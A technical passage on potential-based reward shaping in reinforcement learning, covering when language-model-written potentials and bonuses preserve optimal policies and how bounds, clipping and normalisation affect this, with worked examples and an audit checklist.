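In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) apply the theorem to a language model's estimate of progress. The model divides a task into subgoals, such as picking up a key. It then reads a description of the state and scores how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal, from 0 to 1. The potential is this score multiplied by a constant c. They state that any bounded potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, however wrong the scores are.

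A numerical check used an environment with three states and γ = 0.9. The action "forward" leads from s0 to s1 and from s1 to s2, where the episode ends with a reward of 1. The action "stay" gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to s0. Without shaping, going forward twice is optimal and gives a discounted return of 0.9. It remained optimal with each of the four potentials tested, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward.

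However, their statement leaves out the condition on the final state. When the potential is 1 everywhere, they report a shaped value of 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 is the leftover γ²Φ(s2), so the episode does stop at s2 with a potential that isn't 0. If Φ(s2) is −10 and the other potentials are 0, the result changes:

| Policy | Without shaping | With Φ(s2) = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, then forward | 0.9 | 0.9 − 8.1 = −7.2 |
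| Forward, then stay, for ever | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Stay in s0 for ever | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The best policy is now to loop between s0 and s1 and never finish. This potential is bounded, so the result contradicts the statement. The proof fails here because it assumes that the episode continues forever. If the agent remained in s2 and kept collecting the shaping term there, it would get back the missing 8.1.

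The scores in their system can't be negative, so this exact case can't arise in it. But the potentials in Grześ's example are never negative either, and they change the best policy when an episode can end in two ways.

A second gap appears when the subgoal changes, because the algorithm scores the states before and after a step against the old subgoal. Suppose that c = 1 and the agent has just picked up the key. The algorithm adds 1.0 for the new state, scored against "pick up the key". On the next step it scores the same state against "open the door" and subtracts only 0.2. This leaves a bonus of 0.8 before discounting, which is nearly as much as the task reward. The agent could then gain by going out of its way to complete a subgoal that contributes nothing to the task.

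Such subgoals are common. When Hounwanou and colleagues had Qwen-2.5 14B write plans for 20 grid tasks, its plans averaged 8.0 subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in plans written by people. On average, 5.3 of the model's subgoals matched nothing in the human plan, and the model's plans covered only 54.8% of the human subgoals.

A short piece of code can close both gaps:

```python
def shaping(phi_now, next_state, next_subgoal, done):
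    phi_next = 0.0 if done else c * score(next_state, next_subgoal)
    return gamma * phi_next - phi_now, phi_next
```

The training program saves `phi_next` and passes it back as `phi_now` on the following step. This guarantees that the two numbers cancel, even if the language model would give a different score when asked again. It also needs only one score per step, whereas Hounwanou and colleagues estimated about two model calls.

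They have not yet tested whether the scores speed up learning. In their trial on DoorKey, they set c to 0 because running the model at every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The agent received only the current subgoal as an extra input. It succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary agent, though the margins of error were very wide. The subgoal never advanced in any run, because the program that detected completed subgoals didn't recognise phrases such as "Move down to reach the wall".

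### The writer's freedom and the form of the reward

The theorem restricts how Φ enters the reward but not who writes Φ or how. An arbitrary program can calculate it, with conditions, nonlinear formulas and memory of earlier steps, provided that the agent can observe whatever the memory adds. Fixed-feature weights can define it too:

Φ(s) = Σ w_i·f_i(s)

Earlier, a language model gave a weight of 2.0 to having the key and 3.0 to the door being open. Consider an agent that has done both and stands one step from the goal, and ignore the closeness features. The same two weights have very different effects depending on the surrounding code:

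| Use of the weights | Standing still for ever | Finishing now |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum paid at each step | 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Weighted sum used as Φ | −5 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

Both weights are within their allowed range of 0 to 5 and would pass the validator. If the code gives the agent the weighted sum directly as reward, the agent does best by never finishing. If the code uses the sum as a potential, finishing is better by exactly 1, as it is without shaping.

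A free-form program can be safe or unsafe, depending on how the training code uses its output. In *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a function called `compute_reward`, a name they thought the model would understand better, but they used its output as a potential. If the training code had added that output directly to the reward, the function would have been an ordinary free-form reward, with no guarantee of leaving the best behaviour unchanged.

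It is safest for people to write the few lines of code that compute the difference and handle the end of an episode, and for the language model to supply only Φ. The model then can't break the form by leaving out γ. A long program for Φ protects the optimal policy as well as five weights do, though a reviewer may still prefer the weights for other reasons.

### Adding to a task reward and replacing it

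The theorem compares the task reward r with the sum r + F. When a written reward is the only definition of the task, as with Text2Reward's front flip, there is no separate task reward whose optimal policy it could preserve. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats adding to the reward and replacing it as separate categories of methods that adapt the reward during training.

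Hounwanou and colleagues present their guarantee as an advantage over Text2Reward and Eureka. The comparison makes sense only where a trusted task reward exists. Eureka has a fitness measure. If that measure can be written as a reward r, a reviewer can subtract it from the generated reward R and check whether R − r has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). It rarely will, because Eureka doesn't prompt the language model to use that form.

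The safe form doesn't work as a replacement for the task reward either. If the agent trains only on γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with a potential of 0 at the end, every policy has a return of −Φ(s_0), so standing still is as good as reaching the goal. If the goal has a potential of 1, the return includes γ^T, where T is the number of steps taken to reach the goal, and this favours reaching it quickly. But the potential at the goal is then the task reward, and the guarantee no longer protects against a mistake in it.

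### A potential is a first guess

The theorem concerns only the best policy, not how fast the agent finds it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) explains how shaping affects learning. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took partway towards a target that combines the reward and the best estimate for the next state.

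Wiewiora compares two learners. One starts from a table Q_0 and receives the shaping term. The other receives only the task reward but starts from Q_0(s, a) + Φ(s). For the first, the error that drives the first update is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q_0(s′, a′) − Q_0(s, a)

For the second, it is

r + γ·max [Q_0(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q_0(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′, it can move outside the maximum over a′, and the two errors are equal. By induction, the two learners make identical changes to their tables for as long as they have the same experiences. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. If they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as nearly all methods do, they also behave the same way.

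For such a learner, a potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each state. If the learner stores its values in a table, the designer can write the guess into the table and drop the shaping term. Shaping remains useful with neural networks because it is harder to make them start from a chosen function. The equivalence holds for fixed potentials, but Devlin and Kudenko proved that potentials that change over time can't be reduced to starting values.

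The ideal potential is V*(s), the highest expected return from state s. Zou and colleagues show that with this potential, the best action always has an expected immediate reward of 0 and every other action has a negative one. In the key-and-door task, an agent 20 steps from the goal has V* = 0.99^19, or about 0.826. A correct step gives a reward of 0, while a wasted step gives −1% of V*, or about −0.008. The agent can therefore recognise a mistake immediately rather than at the end of the episode. Nobody knows V* before training, but it suggests that potentials in this task should lie between 0 and 1 and rise towards the goal.

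A bad starting estimate takes time to correct. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the error, so an estimate that starts 10 too high needs 44 updates to come within 0.1 of the right value, even if the target is correct from the beginning. The direction of the error also matters. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low, but grows at most polynomially if they are optimistic and the environment has no randomness.

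### Paying a bonus back later

Some useful bonuses are hard to write as a potential. Exploration bonuses, for example, reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so they depend on everything it has seen before. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, widen the safe class to include them. They allow Φ to depend on any variables and prove that the optimal policies stay the same if, at each time t, the expected value of

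γ^(N−t)·Φ_N − Φ_t

doesn't depend on the action taken at that time. N is the time at which the episode ends. Setting the final potential to 0, as Grześ does, is one way to meet this condition when Φ_t doesn't depend on the action either.

Their simplest method needs no explicit potential. The agent receives each bonus as usual, and on the last step the training code subtracts all of them, adjusted for the discount. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the agent gets 0.20 for the key on step 5 and finishes on step 20, the final deduction is 0.20 / 0.99^15, or about 0.23. After discounting, this deduction exactly cancels the bonus.

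A more general version can subtract each bonus at any later step, or in parts, as long as the parts add up to the whole. Forbes and colleagues prove that this version covers every potential-based term that preserves the optimal policies. Both methods require each bonus to depend only on what has happened so far. The program that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for DoorKey meets this requirement, so a person could use either method to keep its bonuses from changing the optimal policies, without rewriting the bonuses.

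Deducting the bonuses at the last step only works if every episode ends. In the version of the key-and-door task without a step limit, an agent that stands still for ever never reaches the last step and keeps its bonuses. With a limit, the deduction can become very large. A bonus of 0.02 per step over a 360-step episode leads to a deduction of about 72, compared with a task reward of 1. Forbes and colleagues warn that large deductions at the end may at first teach the agent that late states are bad. To reduce this effect, they subtract the average bonus at every step. In tests on DoorKey and a cliff-walking task, their methods kept the agent from settling on a worse policy, and some versions also sped up learning.

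### Potentials from language and vision-language models

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways to get a potential from a language model. In the first, the model wrote code for the potential and revised the code over 20 rounds. In the second, it picked the better of two short stretches of behaviour. In the third, it suggested goals, and the potential measured how close the agent was to one of them. The researchers gave the model only examples of behaviour, not the actual task, so one potential could serve many tasks.

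In grid tasks where the agent has to find an object, all three potentials generally led to faster learning than exploration bonuses did. They also helped with objects that did not appear in the examples. The fixed form protects the optimal policy, but the potentials written as code were less stable than the other two and worsened most when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4. The small Llama 2 model could not write working code, though potentials from its preferences and goals were only slightly worse than those from the GPT models.

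Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used plans to define potentials. For three longer tasks, including one with keys and a door, the potential was the number of completed subgoals in the plan. Even a plan with only one of the four or five subgoals sped up learning, and complete plans helped much more. Their formula is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without γ, so the theorem doesn't cover it exactly as written.

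Plans made of single movements were less reliable. On a small DoorKey grid, none of four language models wrote a valid plan when asked directly. When a program checked each move and rejected impossible ones, only GPT-3.5 succeeded. The potentials based on these plans were assigned to pairs of states and actions, which the original theorem doesn't cover. Forbes and colleagues note that one version of such potentials preserves the optimal policy only if the learner adds the potential back when it chooses actions, and that a later version turned out not to preserve it.

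The most direct comparison of potentials with ordinary bonuses comes from Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They showed a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, two pictures of a robot and asked which was closer to the goal. A small neural network learned a score r(s) that reproduces these preferences, under the assumption that the model prefers picture 1 with probability

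exp(r(s_1)) / [exp(r(s_1)) + exp(r(s_2))]

The potential is the score mapped into the range from 0 to 0.9, and it is 0 at the end of each episode. The system keeps collecting new preferences during training and recomputes the stored shaping terms after each update.

They compared this with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as the reward, and added the task reward to it so that both agents had the same goal. They ran each method five times per task. A separate test with 10,000 comparisons per task measured the accuracy of the model's answers. In that test, always choosing the same picture would be right 49.5% of the time.

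| Task | Accuracy | Score used as potential | Score paid directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Better than task reward alone | Similar improvement |
| Stove burner | 70.2% | Better | Hindered learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Better | Hindered learning |
| Pressing a button | 59.4% | Better, and faster than a human-written dense reward | Hindered learning |
| Opening a window | 54.7% | Better | Similar improvement |
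| Opening a door | 48.5% | Slightly better | Worse than task reward alone |
| Opening a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better | Worse than task reward alone |

Using the score directly as an added reward hindered learning on the burner task, where 70.2% of the answers were right, but helped on the window task, where only 54.7% were. The accuracy of the answers is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to reward the agent with them directly. When the score was used as a potential, learning was never worse than with the task reward alone.

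Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents on the door task at each rate. Agents clearly did better than with random answers only once accuracy reached 60%. But even when every answer was wrong, agents learned the task. They learned more slowly at first and eventually did better than agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suspect that even misleading potentials make the agent explore more. The small gains on the door and drawer tasks may have the same cause, so they are weak evidence that the model contributed useful knowledge.

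The upper limit of 0.9 helps the agent learn, though the guarantee holds without it. When the agent reaches the goal and the episode ends, it receives the task reward of 1, minus the potential of the state it has just left. With potentials capped at 0.9, this is at least 0.1. If that state had a potential of 3, the agent would receive −2 for reaching the goal. Reaching the goal would still be optimal, because staying away gives a lower total reward in the long run, but an agent early in training might learn to avoid it.

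### What the guarantee costs

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the task reward even when that reward is bad. In CoastRunners, for example, adding a potential that rises with progress round the course would leave circling as the optimal policy.

For the same reason, no potential can get the agent to shut the door behind it. The earlier program could because its penalty for finishing with the door open deliberately changed the task. People therefore have to put everything they want from the agent into the task reward and use the potential only for hints about how to achieve it. If a language model writes both, the theorem guarantees only that the hints won't change the best behaviour.

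The guarantee also does not cover an agent that stops training before it reaches an optimal policy. Two potentials that preserve the same optimal policies may produce very different agents after a million steps, and Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. The only way to find out whether a potential helps is to train with it and compare the result with training on the task reward alone.

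## What bounds on a reward guarantee, and what they do not

A limit on the size of a written reward is easy to impose and check, but it does not by itself protect the best behaviour. Policy invariance depends mainly on the form of the shaping term, so even a tiny term can be harmful, while a huge one can be harmless. The proof of invariance needs a bound only when an episode never ends. In that case the leftover term γ^T·Φ(s_T) has to shrink to 0, and a bound on the potential Φ ensures that it does.

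| Form of the shaping term | Bounded | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 0 where an episode ends | The optimal policies stay the same | They stay the same if every episode ends, but can change if one can go on for ever |
| Any other form | The optimal policies can change | They can change, and there may be no best policy at all |

In the first row, it is the potential Φ that has to be bounded. A limit on the difference is not enough.

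### Small bonuses add up

Suppose the task reward is 1 and a language model adds 0.05 for every step the agent spends at the door. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays there forever collects 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, counted from its arrival. Fetching the key and reaching the door takes 11 steps, so this is worth about 4.5 at the start of the episode. Solving the task is worth 0.83, so the optimal policy is to wait at the door and never walk through.

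Finishing is worth about 0.92 to an agent at the door with the key. Waiting is worth more once the bonus exceeds about 0.009 per step.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own DoorKey rewards. They note that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or a later finish, and that even a one-time bonus can change which route the agent prefers, so they claim no invariance guarantee.

Without a bound, the same mistake gets worse. If the bonus starts at 0.05 and rises by another 0.05 with each step at the door, waiting forever has a discounted return of 0.05 / (1 − 0.99)² = 500. If the bonus doubles at every step, the return is infinite. An agent that waits from the start and one that wastes a hundred steps first both have an infinite return, so they can't be ranked by return.

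By contrast, a potential of 1,000 for having the key does no harm, because the 990 that the agent gains for picking it up cancels out later. The smaller gain from a potential of 0.3 canceled out in the same way.

### A potential that grows without limit

An agent is in an endless corridor with squares numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. On each square it can stop, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or walk on, which gives no reward. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to stop immediately, for a return of 1. Walking on for ever gives a return of 0.

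Now add shaping with the potential Φ(n) = 2γ^(−n), which is 2 on square 0, about 2.2 on square 1 and about 5.7 on square 10. The shaping term for walking from square n to square n + 1 is

γ·2γ^(−(n+1)) − 2γ^(−n) = 0

so walking on for ever still earns 0. An agent that stops on square n gets the task reward of 1 but loses the potential of that square. Its return is

γ^n·(1 − 2γ^(−n)) = γ^n − 2

This is −1 on square 0, −1.1 on square 1 and close to −2 far down the corridor. Stopping is now worse than walking on at every square, so the best policy is never to stop, which was previously the worst of the sensible policies.

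The shaping term has the right form, and the potential is 0 at the end of the episode. The proof fails because the potential grows as fast as the discount shrinks it. After T steps of walking, the leftover term is γ^T·2γ^(−T) = 2, however large T is. Shaping therefore lowers the return of an agent that stops by 2, the initial potential, but doesn't change the return of an agent that never stops.

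*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) points out that, in general, the potential form alone does not guarantee that the optimal policies are preserved if the potential is unbounded. An unbounded potential can still be harmless if it grows slowly enough. With Φ(n) = n, for example, the leftover term is T·0.9^T, which shrinks to 0 as T grows, and stopping immediately remains best.

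Limiting the shaping term does not replace limiting the potential. Suppose a corridor forks into two endless branches in which the agent can only move forward. Entering the right branch gives a task reward of 0.5, and the language model adds a bonus of 1 for entering the left one, which makes the agent choose the wrong branch. The bonus never exceeds 1, and it has the potential form if Φ is γ^(−n) on the nth square of the left branch and 0 everywhere else. The shaping term is then 1 on the first step into the left branch and 0 on every later step, but Φ grows without limit along that branch.

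Jenner and colleagues prove a result that covers this case, for bounded shaping terms in endless episodes where the agent may be able to choose between possible next states. Such a term is safe for every task reward and every environment with the same possible moves if and only if it comes from a bounded potential.

None of this can happen with finitely many states, because the largest of finitely many numbers is a bound. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* defines its environments as having finitely many states, and the key-and-door grid does too. In such environments, no real-valued potential can change the optimal policies through its size alone.

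A program can leave the finite-state case without anyone noticing. If a potential depends on a step counter, the counter becomes part of the state, and the number of states is no longer finite. Robots have continuous positions, so they already have infinitely many states. For a robot reaching towards a cup, a language model might reasonably write Φ = 1 / distance. A robot that halves its distance at every step doubles its potential each time, faster than a discount factor of 0.99 can shrink it, so it gains more by approaching forever than by touching the cup. Rounding in the computer would eventually end this, but adding a small constant to the distance removes the problem.

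### How much a bounded term can cost

A bound on an arbitrary shaping term does guarantee something, though usually not much. Suppose the term is never larger than ε in either direction. Over an endless episode it can then change the return of any policy by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves this step for any policy. Now let π* be an optimal policy for the task reward and π′ an optimal policy for the shaped reward. Write G for the expected task return and G′ for the expected shaped return. Then

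G(π′) ≥ G′(π′) − ε / (1 − γ)
≥ G′(π*) − ε / (1 − γ)
≥ G(π*) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

The middle line holds because π′ is at least as good as π* under the shaped reward. Each of the other two lines allows for the largest possible change in return. An agent trained to optimality on the shaped reward therefore loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ) of task return. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) states the same bound for any two reward functions that differ by at most ε.

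The bound is 10 when ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. The task return cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 10 rules out nothing. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require an ε of 0.0005.

If the term is never negative, it can only raise returns, and the bound falls to ε / (1 − γ). For the door bonus, that is 5, which is still useless. A step limit helps little. The sum ε + γε + … is 100ε without a limit, about 97ε with a limit of 360 steps, and about 63ε with a limit of 100.

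No sharper bound holds in general. Suppose an agent chooses forever between a left lever that gives a task reward of 0.099 per pull and a right lever that gives nothing. A shaping term of −0.05 on the left and +0.05 on the right makes the right lever better by 0.001, so the agent always pulls it. The agent then loses 0.099 of task reward per step, or 9.9 in total, which is almost the 10 that the bound allows.

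For a term with the potential form, however, the bound is far above the true loss, which is 0. The key's potential of 1,000 produces a shaping term of −1,000 when the agent drops it, so ε = 1,000 and the bound is 200,000.

A small enough term leaves the optimum exactly as it was, whatever its form. If every policy that isn't optimal falls short of the best return by more than 2ε / (1 − γ), the term can't lift any of them into first place. In the key-and-door task, the best solution takes 20 steps and the next best 21, which costs 1% of the return, or about 0.0083. The term must therefore stay below

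0.0083 × (1 − 0.99) / 2 ≈ 0.00004

per step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* proves the corresponding result state by state. If the best action in every state beats all others by at least ι, then any change to the reward smaller than ι(1 − γ) / 2 leaves the optimal policy the same.

The door bonus only becomes harmful at about 0.009, roughly 200 times this limit. The limit is so strict because it has to hold for every possible term of that size, including one designed to reward exactly the wrong actions. But a bonus of 0.00004 would teach the agent very little. For an arbitrary term, a bound tight enough to protect the optimum usually makes the term too small to guide the agent usefully.

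### Clipping the potential and clipping the difference

Clipping seems like a cautious way to impose a bound, but it can destroy policy invariance where there was no problem before. Suppose an agent can walk round a loop of four states with potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3. The last step of the loop takes it from 3 back to 0. The training code clips every shaping term to between −1 and 1:

| Step | Shaping term | After clipping | Discounted, after clipping |
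|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.990 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.970 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.951 |
| 3 to 0 | −3 | −1 | −0.970 |
| Whole loop | 0 after discounting | | 1.94 |

Without clipping, one trip round the loop is worth exactly 0. With clipping, it is worth about 1.94, and repeating it forever is worth 1.94 / (1 − 0.99⁴), or about 49. This happens because the agent makes progress in steps too small to be clipped, then loses it all in one large step, and clipping removes most of the penalty for that step.

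Bahrpeyma describes a failure of the same kind from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress and learned to ride in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces well-known failures like this one to shaping rewards that lack the potential-based form. A reward that has this form can lose it when clipped.

Clipping the potential itself is safe, as long as the code uses the same clipped value when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. If the code clips the potentials in the loop at 1, they become 0, 1, 1 and 1. The shaping terms are then 0.99, −0.01, −0.01 and −1, and their discounted sum is 0 again.

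The drawback is that the last three states now have the same potential. Dividing the potentials by 3 also keeps every shaping term between −1 and 1, but loses no information. Clipping the difference is harmless only if it never changes a shaping term. For a potential between 0 and B, the shaping term always lies between −B and γB, so a limit of B or more has no effect.

The earlier shaping code can apply the bound in the right place if it passes each score through a short function before using it as a potential:

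```python
import math

def bounded_phi(raw):
    if not math.isfinite(raw):
        return 0.0                    # any fixed value is safe
    return max(0.0, min(1.0, raw))
```

The check for finite numbers prevents a malformed score from silently becoming the highest potential. A program that divides zero by zero may produce NaN ("not a number"), and in Python, `min(1.0, NaN)` returns 1.0.

Clipping the total reward is riskier still, because it can remove part of the reward signal for the task itself, as it did with the collision penalty in REvolve's driving reward. *ReviewGuard* (2026), on peer review assisted by language models, defends a milder case. Its reward is 10 minus 1.8 times the distance between a rating and a target score for the reviewed paper's later impact, plus a bonus for recognising important papers. This can fall to about −6.2, but the training code raises anything below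 1 to 1. *ReviewGuard* argues that this does not change which rating is best, because the best rating earns nearly 10 and is not clipped.

That is true when the rater can work out the target, but it can fail when the target is uncertain. Suppose, ignoring the bonus, that a paper's target score is 1 with a probability of 40%, 5.5 with 20% and 10 with 40%. Without clipping, a cautious rating of 5.5 earns 3.52 on average and an extreme rating of 1 earns 1.90. Clipping raises the extreme rating's average to 4.78 and leaves the cautious rating's unchanged. Limiting the worst outcomes makes a risky rating more attractive, even though the highest possible reward is the same as before.

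### Rescaling and normalisation

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant does not change which policies are optimal, though *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) restricts this to learners without regularisation. Some algorithms regularise by giving the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, and halving the task reward doubles the relative weight of that bonus.

Multiplying only the shaping term by a constant is safe if the term is potential-based, because the result is still potential-based, with a rescaled potential. Multiplying the door bonus isn't safe, because raising it from 0.005 to 0.05 turns a harmless bonus into a ruinous one.

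Adding a constant to every reward is safe if all episodes are equally long or all are endless. Otherwise the constant affects when the agent should finish to maximize its reward. In the key-and-door task, an extra 0.05 on every step rewards the agent for staying away from the goal. Over an endless episode, it is worth 5, as much as the door bonus.

Training code often does both at once through reward normalisation. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards so far, and replaces each reward r with

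(r − μ) / σ

Suppose the key-and-door task also has a penalty of 0.1 for bumping into a wall, and an untrained agent bumps into one on half its steps. The mean reward is then about −0.05, so subtracting it adds 0.05 to the reward at every step. Before the division by σ, standing still forever is worth 5, while stepping onto the goal is worth 1.05. As the agent learns to stand still, the mean rises towards 0, so this extra reward fades, but by then the agent may have stopped looking for the goal. Dividing by σ without subtracting the mean avoids the problem.

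Dividing rewards by a changing σ can also stop potentials from cancelling. If picking up the key gives 0.297 when σ is 0.1, the agent receives 2.97 after the division. If σ has risen to 0.2 by the time it drops the key, it loses only 1.5. Within one episode σ normally changes much less than this, so the mismatch is usually small, but it is largest early in training, when the statistics change fastest. Bahrpeyma adds that normalising the combined reward during training can change the balance between the task reward and the shaping term, and suggests monitoring the two separately.

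Several systems try to make the statistics more stable. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which trains a language model on several medical rewards with different scales, measures each reward's mean and standard deviation once and then freezes them, because running estimates fluctuated sharply early in training. The scaling and shift applied to each reward therefore stay the same throughout training. *K-Score* (2026) treats each observed return or advantage as a noisy measurement and estimates the underlying value with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity. This helps with stability, but the scale still changes during training.

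Normalising whole returns has a different effect from normalising single rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) considers episodes of a fixed length and a standard policy-gradient learner, which makes actions more likely when the return that followed them was high. If the learner normalises its returns, multiplying every reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to every reward doesn't change what it learns. The result depends on the fixed length, because when an agent can end the episode early, a constant added at each step adds more to the return of long episodes than short ones, and normalisation can't remove the difference.

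### What a bound is good for

Bounds are useful for reasons other than policy invariance. Bahrpeyma distinguishes "objective safety", meaning that shaping preserves the intended optimum, from the stability of learning. Potential-based shaping provides only objective safety. Keeping rewards within a sensible range helps make learning stable.

Many algorithms update a policy in proportion to the advantage, a measure of how much better an action turned out than expected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that very large advantages can make an update too large, while tiny ones can shrink it almost to zero. A common remedy is to subtract the average advantage in each batch and divide by the standard deviation. This changes the direction of the update as well as its size, so it has no exact theoretical justification, but it often improves training. The average and standard deviation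 are less reliable when batches are small.

Large potentials cause a problem of their own, even though the optimum is safe. If a step raises the potential from Φ to Φ + δ, the shaping term is

γ(Φ + δ) − Φ = γδ − (1 − γ)Φ

This is positive only if δ is greater than (1 − γ)Φ / γ. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 3, a step forward has to raise the potential by more than about 0.03, or the agent receives a small penalty for making progress. At a potential of 300, the step has to raise it by more than about 3.

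*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses these wrong signals and considers a potential that grows exponentially. Every step of a given size then multiplies the potential by the same factor, so whether the agent gets a reward or a penalty no longer depends on how far it has come. But the paper warns that such a potential can make the agent's Q-values too large or too small to be useful. According to Bahrpeyma, the paper also found that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning with neural networks, although in theory such a constant makes no difference in endless tasks.

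A bound also limits the damage from a single malformed answer. Suppose a language model misplaces a decimal point and one step gives a reward of 1,000,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single update makes a Q-value wrong by about 100,000, and undoing this takes many more updates. If the reward were limited to 1, the same update would cause an error of only about 0.1. The validator for the five weights similarly protects against NaN and infinity, which Python's JSON reader accepts as numbers, because neither passes the test that a weight lies between 0 and 5.

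A reviewer can work out the range of a weighted sum without running the environment. Five features between 0 and 1, each with a weight between 0 and 5, give a sum between 0 and 25. If the code adds this sum to the reward at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, the agent can collect up to 25 / (1 − 0.99) = 2,500 from it. The guarantee then limits the loss in task return only to 2,500, which is too large to be useful. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the sum could be at most 0.001, and each weight at most 0.0002. A sum used as a potential needs no such limit, though dividing it by 25 brings it to the scale of the task reward.

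### A clipped correction without a guarantee

A system can benefit from clipping without claiming policy invariance. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to do multi-step tasks, such as buying a product that matches a description. A program called a verifier checks at the end whether the agent succeeded. The basic training method compares several attempts at the same task and gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so when the agent buys the wrong product, a useful search is penalized as much as the purchase.

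VICT breaks the verifier into its separate checks, such as whether the price is within the budget. It then looks for recorded evidence that a particular action affected a check, and adjusts the advantage of that action:

A_final = A_base + λ·clip(A_VICT, −c, c)

Here A_base is the original advantage, A_VICT the proposed correction, c the clipping limit and λ a scaling factor. When the evidence is missing or ambiguous, VICT makes no correction. It logs each correction with the action, the check and the evidence.

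Li and colleagues state that their corrections lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping. The corrections are not differences of a potential, and they directly change the policy updates. The verifier's final verdict remains the target, but the corrections may bias what the agent learns. Experiments are needed to tell whether any such bias helps.

In the experiments, the corrections raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.6% to 93.7% on household tasks in a text-based simulator and from 66.1% to 83.6% on shopping tasks. When the corrections were attached to the same number of randomly chosen actions, success was 79.4% and 67.3%, about the same as with no corrections. Misplaced corrections did no visible harm in this experiment, as one would hope when corrections are bounded, but the gain depended on attaching them to the right actions.

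The bound itself needs checking too. Li and colleagues set c near the top of the range of base advantages and define λ as

λ = 0.5 × median|A_base| / (median|A_VICT| + 0.000001)

Only 18.6% of actions on the household tasks and 15.3% on the shopping tasks received a correction. The median correction over all actions would therefore be 0, and with a typical base advantage near 1, λ would be about 500,000. The median is presumably taken over only the nonzero corrections, which would give a sensible value. A reviewer who checked only the clipping limit c would miss a mistake such as including the zeros, because the code multiplies by λ after clipping, which makes the largest possible correction λc.

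## Checking a reward before training

A reviewer can find many faults in a reward function before any agent trains on it. A sensible audit is to read the function, calculate how much reward an agent could collect, and then use the function to score recorded behaviour. These checks can't establish what an agent will learn, but most take minutes, while a training run can take days.

### List the terms and their sizes

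The reviewer first lists every term in the reward, with its unit, its typical size and the steps on which it is nonzero. When the model only sets weights on fixed features, the people who wrote the features can supply most of this list once, because only the weights change afterwards. Module specifications in MLREF give names and inputs but no output range, so the reviewer has to add one. For a free-form program, the reviewer has to extract the terms from the code. This is usually possible because most reward functions written in Python are weighted sums, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares Eureka and similar systems.

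The effect of a weight depends on the scale of its feature. Suppose a robot's reward has a weight of 1.0 on a measure of smooth motion that averages 0.01, and a weight of 0.1 on the height of an object, which averages 5 centimetres. Smoothness contributes 1.0 × 0.01 = 0.01 per step. Height contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is 50 times as much, although its weight is a tenth as large. If someone changes the unit to metres but keeps the same weights, the average height becomes 0.05 and its contribution falls to 0.005, half that of smoothness.

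The list should include each term's range as well as its average, because averages can mislead too. If the height stays between 4.99 and 5.01 centimetres whatever the robot does, the term varies by only 0.002 per step, so it hardly affects which action is best. But it still adds about 0.5 to the total reward for every extra step, which encourages the robot to make the episode last longer.

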